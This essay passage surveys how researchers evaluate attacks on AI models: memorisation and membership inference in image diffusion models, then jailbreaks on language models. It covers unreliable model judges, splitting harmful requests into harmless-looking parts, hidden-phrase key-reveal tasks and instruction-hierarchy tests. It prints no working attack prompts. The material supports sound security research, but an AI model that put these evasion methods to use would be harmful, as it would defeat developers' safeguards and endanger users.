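In another experiment, they hid the left half of 100 photographs and used diffusion models to fill it in 5,000 times. The best results were much closer to the original when the photograph had been in the training set. Without comparing these models to ones that hadn't been trained on the photograph, they couldn't have ruled out that the missing half was just easy to guess.

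Membership inference also worked better on image generators than on classifiers. It identified 71% of training images at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with less than 20% for the best CIFAR-10 classifiers. Nasr and colleagues suggest that longer training may partly explain this. They found that the identification rate rose from 7% to nearly 100% as the generated pictures improved. But they measured this at successive stages of training, so better pictures always came with more passes through the data.

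They also compared published models that other teams had trained on all of CIFAR-10. Using a million generated images from each model, they recovered 301 training images from a diffusion model and 150 from a GAN with the same FID of 2.9. Removing near-duplicates from the training set before training a new diffusion model reduced the number of recovered images from 1,280 to 986.

### The same questions on large image generators

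Nasr and colleagues also attacked Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public model that generates images from text, and Imagen, a private model from Google. They could not search Stable Diffusion's 160 million training images as thoroughly as CIFAR-10, so they focused on the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated ones. Among 175 million generated images, they confirmed 94 copies by pixel distance, and 109 in total when they included copies identified by eye. For Imagen, they tried only the 1,000 most duplicated images and recovered 23.

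They conclude that Imagen memorises at a much higher rate. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the top 1,000 images have more duplicates than the top 350,000, and duplicates are easier to recover. A separate search for unusual images is better evidence. It recovered 3 of 500 from Imagen, each of which appeared only once in the training data, and none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion.

| Finding on CIFAR-10 | On the large generators |
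|---|---|
| Diffusion models reproduce individual training images | Held for both |
| Duplicates increase copying | Held for Stable Diffusion, apparently more strongly |
| Unusual images are more exposed | Held for Imagen; no sign of it in Stable Diffusion |
| Better models leak more | Consistent with Imagen, but it also differs in size, data and training time |
| Diffusion models leak more than GANs | Not tested |

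The evidence on duplicates is weaker than it looks, because the main search of Stable Diffusion covered only duplicated images. The 109 images found in Stable Diffusion also can't be compared with the 2.5% recovered from CIFAR-10, because they came from a search for the likeliest cases and don't show how much the model has memorised overall.

Large pictures are better than small ones for showing that a single image is a copy. A 512×512 reproduction of a particular photograph of a person is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so nobody has to retrain the model to prove copying. Two 32×32 pictures of blue sky, however, can easily match by chance.

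### Why substitutes for retraining can mislead

Membership inference produces a score rather than a recognisable picture, so evaluating it can require retraining the model many times. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) puts the cost of training Stable Diffusion once at $600,000. At that price, training 16 models would cost nearly $10 million, and training 256 would cost more than $150 million. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also consider such retraining impractical for generative models, including language models.

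Researchers have therefore looked for non-members elsewhere. *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* (2023) compared 2,500 images from LAION, the collection used to train Stable Diffusion, with 2,500 from another collection, COCO. The test appeared to work well. But *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) showed that a simple classifier could tell the two collections apart by the images' content, without using the generator, so a test that seems to detect training images may only be detecting which collection they came from.

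The CIFAR-10 experiments avoid this mistake because members and non-members come from the same collection, but they can still greatly overstate how well the same tests would work on a large generator. In the experiments that Liang and You reviewed, the models went through their training images between 400 and 4,096 times, whereas Stable Diffusion v1.5 went through its much larger training set about once. More passes make it easier to distinguish training images from other images.

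Liang and You tested existing membership inference methods on three large models trained for only one pass over their data, using non-members that resembled the members much more closely. The methods performed much worse. They concluded that membership inference was not yet a reliable way to detect unauthorised use of images.

One of their models, Kohaku-XL, had a set of images randomly held out of its final training. When developers publish such a set, others can measure a test's false-alarm rate without retraining the model. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can establish how well even a future, better test works in practice without suitable non-members. A random held-out set still doesn't show how the model would have treated a particular training image if the developer had left it out.

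### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Researchers can still look for memorised training images in finished models. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, found memorised pictures in a single copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4 without using its training data or captions. Some of the pictures were room scenes that online shops use to display different artworks. An image search found near-identical pictures on the web, and earlier researchers had traced the same scenes to duplicated training images. The method also worked on a CIFAR-10 model. It shows that a model has memorised particular images, but not what share of the training set it has memorised.

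Exact copying seems to have become less common. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes it as much rarer in newer models trained on data without duplicates, and studies only partial copying in Stable Diffusion v2.0. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer fully reproduced a picture that version 1.4 had memorised, but still kept recognisable elements such as a person's pose. But these versions differ in more than the number of duplicates in their training data. Researchers would have to train the same large model with and without duplicates to isolate their effect, as Nasr and colleagues did on the smaller scale of CIFAR-10.

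The size of the dataset itself also matters. Sharma and Martiniani cite a 2025 study by Bonnaire and colleagues, which found that the training time before a diffusion model starts to memorise grows roughly in proportion to the number of training images, while the time it needs to produce good pictures stays about the same. A developer with a large dataset can therefore stop training after the pictures become good but before much memorisation begins. A small dataset leaves less time to do this.

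New membership tests still rely heavily on standard datasets. In *DIME*, Do and Alabi (2026) tested theirs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CelebA, ImageNet and STL10-U. It identified up to three times as many members as earlier tests at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models* (2025) includes Stable Diffusion v1.5, but omits older methods, such as that of Hilprecht and colleagues, because they don't transfer well to diffusion models.

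Some checks do not require retraining. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that the success of Carlini and colleagues' method closely follows the ratio between a model's error on test images and its error on training images. A developer can calculate this ratio from one model, but it describes the model's overall risk and does not show whether a particular image was in the training set. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that a negative result for an individual image does not prove the developer left it out.

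Nasr and colleagues suggest that, before training a model, developers create a pool of artificial images and add a random selection of them to the training data. Developers can later check whether the model treats the added images differently from the rest of the pool. This method needs only one training run. In a trial with images of random noise, some reached the highest possible memorisation score after the researchers had inserted them only twice. Results for noise may not apply to ordinary photographs, though, and outsiders can't add images to the training data of a model that a company has already trained.

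## Language models: security research without a small standard test

Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots, have no small test that everyone uses. Image researchers can usually fall back on MNIST or CIFAR-10 when a large model is too expensive to study. Much security research on language models concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers often test jailbreaks on the commercial chatbots that the public uses.

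Rando and three colleagues argue that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones. They posted their position paper in February 2025 as "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate". They published it in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, under the title "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". (ML is machine learning, and an LLM is a large language model.) Two of the four, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had helped to break many published defences for image classifiers.

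### The comparison with CIFAR-10

An attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier succeeds if the label becomes wrong and no pixel value has moved by more than 8/255. A program can check both conditions. A jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer is harmful, but nobody has formally defined "harmful". Researchers also haven't agreed on a limit to what the attacker may change. Image researchers needed a limit because an attacker could otherwise replace a cat with a dog, and the label "dog" would then be correct. A chatbot's developer wants it never to give certain answers, whatever the input, so researchers usually allow any text at all, and some let the attacker retrain the model. Without an agreed limit, attacks are hard to compare, and trivial cases can count as successes, such as asking a model to repeat a harmful text that the attacker has just typed in.

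Attacks on CIFAR-10 are easy to automate because a program can follow the gradient in small steps. Text can't be changed in such small steps because there is nothing halfway between two words. There is also no formula for harm, so the program has to pursue a substitute goal, such as making the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Rando and colleagues, citing a 2024 study, write that people still find better attacks than programs do.

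Weak attacks make defences look strong. Image researchers can check for this by letting the attack change the image more and more, until any defence must fail. If the attack still fails, it is too weak. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that this check doesn't carry over to language models. Automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit on the input and no defence in place, so a failed attack is poor evidence that a defence works. Adversarial training is also harder for language models, because it needs a steady supply of strong attacks and developers can mostly train only against those they already know.

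Scoring is the third difficulty. A program can score a CIFAR-10 classifier by counting correct labels, but someone has to read a chatbot's answers and decide which are harmful. A defence can also make a chatbot less useful, and a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. This loss of usefulness is also hard to measure, because people use chatbots for too many purposes for one test to cover.

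Rando and colleagues find similar difficulties in five other areas. In membership inference, for example, it is no longer clear what counts as a training example. A model may reproduce much of the plot of Harry Potter after training on reviews and fan discussions but not on the book.

### Who decides whether an answer is harmful

Early jailbreak studies searched the model's answers for fixed phrases. Most now use another language model as a judge. Rando and colleagues point out that many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is harmless, and that attackers can fool the judge as well as the model.

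A defence may also miss the same harmful answers as the judge used to evaluate it. Suppose a model writes 100 harmful answers and the judge can recognise 80 of them. If the defence is a filter built on a model similar to the judge, it may block those same 80. The other 20 then get through, and the judge counts none of them as harmful.

People can't always judge whether an attack on a language model succeeded, because few readers can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. The practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) were unsure whether to count an answer with fictional instructions that pose no real risk. One of them had run a competition that produced more than 2 million chats, too many for people to read.

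*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest check of judges among these recent studies. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and ran five kinds of test attack on four models with public parameters. One automatic judge selected the answers it classified as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. They compared the human ratings with the verdicts of four other judges.

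On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, many judges did little better than guessing. For requests with no attack, one judge was right 45% of the time on one model's answers and 58% on another's. Moving the threshold between "harmful" and "harmless" didn't help.

People rated only answers that another judge had already flagged, so these figures don't mean that judges are wrong about half of everything a chatbot writes. The sample leaves out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But flagged answers are the ones that count as successful attacks. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers they rated (22%) harmful, though the percentages printed beside the counts are reversed.

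The errors add up when an attack makes many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. If a researcher collects 100 harmless answers to one request and records a success when the judge flags any of them, the chance of a false success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. One attack in the study made as many as 10,000 attempts per request. To correct for this, the researchers multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. A reported rate of 80% with a precision of 30% becomes 24%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction.

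Using several judges doesn't solve the problem. The researchers measure agreement as

S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

and p is the share of judges who call an answer harmful. With four judges, S is 1 if they all agree, 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. For several kinds of request, the average S was close to 1, yet the judges consistently disagreed with people.

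Human raters assessed whether the model was trying to comply, so faulty instructions could still count as harmful. This makes the ratings more consistent, but they don't measure whether the answer would help anyone do harm.

### Why others often can't repeat the tests

Companies update many leading models without announcing it, and a chatbot may include filters that outsiders can't see. Schwinn and colleagues describe an attack published in 2023 that worked on several commercial models, some of which later resisted it. Outsiders can't tell whether the developers made the models more robust or only blocked that attack. The MIT group's CIFAR-10 model, by contrast, is still available, so anyone can attack it again. If the judge is also a commercial model, updating it can change the scores even when the model under test stays the same.

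The training data are also usually secret. To study attacks that tamper with the training data, a researcher needs a comparison model trained on clean data. Rando and colleagues note that one training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars.

Models with public parameters avoid the silent updates, but small software differences can still change test results. Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025) built a shared toolbox for these tests, *AdversariaLLM*. They corrected errors in how earlier programs split text into the units a model reads, which raised the measured success of one attack by up to 28% with the same model, data and attack algorithm. They also found that a model often gave different answers when it processed several requests together instead of one at a time, even on settings meant to remove randomness. For one widely used model, the standard software reproduced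 the one-at-a-time answer only 19% of the time, compared with 71% for their version.

Some models add the current date to the input, so a test repeated a month later uses different text. The toolbox records everything the model receives, but results can still vary between computers. RobustBench's image scores varied far less between software versions.

### The recommendation

Rando and colleagues want researchers to state whether each study is meant to advance real-world security or scientific understanding, and reviewers to judge it by that aim. (In 2019, Carlini and colleagues had already listed defending against real attackers and measuring progress in machine learning as separate reasons to test robustness.) In security research, they accept loosely defined problems. Showing that people can manipulate a public chatbot into giving harmful answers is useful even if nobody can say exactly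 how harmful those answers are.

For scientific understanding, Rando and colleagues recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems, much as Grosse recommended toy problems for finding explanations. Robustness to limited pixel changes was one such sub-problem, and it let researchers compare methods and build on earlier results. Rando and colleagues add that if researchers can't solve small, precise problems, they have little hope of solving broad, vague ones. Their argument holds only if the small problem is part of the large one, or at least needs the same techniques. A language-model test that is easy to score but unrelated to any real weakness would not meet that condition.

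### The case for working on the real problem

The opposing view is that researchers had good reason to drop the artificial limits, because small pixel changes were always a stand-in for real attacks. Researchers could define similar limits for text, such as a fixed number of added words, but they can now study the system people use. A weakness found there matters immediately, and the developer can fix it.

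Results on the toy problem support this view. Robustness on CIFAR-10 is still unsolved after a decade of work. Schwinn and colleagues cite defences that did well within the standard test's pixel limit but could fail against changes outside it, such as different colours, weather or objects added to a scene. They also mention weaknesses in leading chatbots that automated tests had missed and people then found by trying simple changes of wording. Researchers who worked only on a formal sub-problem might never have looked for these weaknesses.

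The real problem may also be easier in some respects. A chatbot only has to avoid certain answers altogether, whereas an image classifier must recognise guacamole when it is there and never mistake a cat for it. Developers can filter requests and answers by meaning. Schwinn and colleagues report strong results from such filters, but most detectors of small pixel changes failed. Newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Because models change quickly, a solution to a simplified problem may be obsolete before anyone can use it.

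Rando and colleagues raise several of these objections themselves. They reply that a harmful request can be broken into harmless-looking parts, so "never give this answer" is not as simple a rule as it sounds. They accept that layers of filters protect users but warn that such systems are harder for outsiders to examine. They also accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but doubt that resistance to the worst attacks has improved much.

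The opposing view is convincing for work aimed at security, because a company has to protect the product it sells, and a test on a substitute can miss the weakness that matters. It is less convincing for claims of progress, because these depend on success rates, and the evidence on judges shows how unreliable those rates can be. The slow progress on CIFAR-10 supports both sides. It shows that a precise problem can stay unsolved for a decade, but researchers know this only because they had a stable test. Others can also verify the gains made on that test, though the scores don't measure whether those gains made any real system safer.

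### New small tests

Schwinn and colleagues propose two toy problems that need no judge. One tests whether a model will use a slur, which a program can detect far more easily than harm in general. In the other, a developer trains a model to reveal a secret key only if the input contains a particular hidden phrase. Researchers can easily check whether an input works, and they know in advance that at least one does. If an automated search fails to find one, the search is too weak. This restores part of the check that image researchers had. Schwinn and colleagues also ask companies to keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers for a guaranteed period.

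Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, a study that Tramèr also worked on, avoid judging harm by making harmless questions forbidden. They instruct or train a model to refuse school mathematics or multiple-choice biology questions, apply existing jailbreaks, and compare the answers with the known solutions. Their measure is

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

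"Before" refers to the original model without the added refusals, and "after" counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%. Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, but the worst reduced it by up to 92% on mathematics. A judge that counted every non-refusal as a success would not have detected this difference.

Anyone can check these answers, and other researchers can repeat most of the work because the questions are available and most of the models have public parameters. But a model trained to refuse sums may not behave like one trained to refuse dangerous requests. Nikolić and colleagues partly address this by rewording sums to mention bombs, which triggers a commercial model's own safety training. They keep only questions the model still answers correctly when the wording mentions unicorns instead, so strange wording alone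 doesn't explain the errors.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a project at OpenAI, test whether a model obeys the right instruction when two conflict. Instructions from the system come first, followed by those from the application's developer, the user, and any text that a software tool returns. Let B be the set of answers still allowed and C the set that satisfies the next instruction. The rule is

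new B = B ∩ C if the two sets share any answer; otherwise B stays the same

If the system message requires the word "kiwi" and the user forbids it, no answer satisfies both, so the model should ignore the user's instruction. A short Python program checks the answer, which makes the definition of success precise, and attackers may write whatever they like in the lower-priority message. Other tasks penalise a model for refusing harmless requests. Guo and colleagues left out jailbreaks because a program can't grade them objectively.

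Training on these tasks raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Unsafe behaviour in broader safety tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, so some of the benefit seems to have carried over from simple tasks to more realistic ones. This is harder to check than the original scores, because many of the tests on other kinds of task rely on model judges and some are internal to OpenAI. Outsiders have the tasks and the grading programs, but they can't repeat the training because the model is closed.

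A similar test has a setting that resembles a perturbation budget. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) increases the number of priority levels from 6 to 8 and then 12 while keeping the number of instructions to follow fixed. Every model became less accurate, but the number of conflicts also rose, from none to as many as 11, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The conflicts are also prepared in advance, whereas an attack within ε searches for the worst case for each model.

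Rules can also score agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) has 155 cases, each with conditions that a program checks against a record of what the agent did. A model judge that did not see the program's verdicts agreed with them in 92.9% to 94.2% of cases. The paper keeps the rules as its main measure because others can rerun them. However, two of the three agents in this comparison use closed models, so others can repeat the scoring more reliably than the agents' behaviour.

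*BEAVER* (2025) calculates guaranteed limits on how often a model breaks a fixed rule, such as never including any of 3,294 listed e-mail addresses in an answer. Suppose the program has examined answers with a total probability of 90%, including rule-breaking answers with a total probability of 2%. The remaining 10% could all be safe or all break the rule, so the true figure lies between 2% and 12%. This result is more definite than one from sampling answers, and it needs no judge. But it covers only the prompts in the test, while a proof of robustness for an image covers every change within the budget.

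ReliableBench, from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, consists of the 41 harmful requests for which automatic judges assess answers most accurately. On these requests, the judges' average accuracy rises to 70%, from either 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures). *A Coin Flip for Safety* chose the requests using the same human ratings it used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new answers may be lower. Even 70% is far below the near-perfect agreement among people who labelled unaltered MNIST digits.

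These tests have no common counterpart to ε. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) states the general problem much as the MIT group did for images, as the highest risk over all permitted attacks. It also defines a neighbourhood of similar texts around each input, but researchers still have to agree which texts belong in it. Adding the word "not" is a tiny change by most measures, yet it can reverse the meaning of a request.
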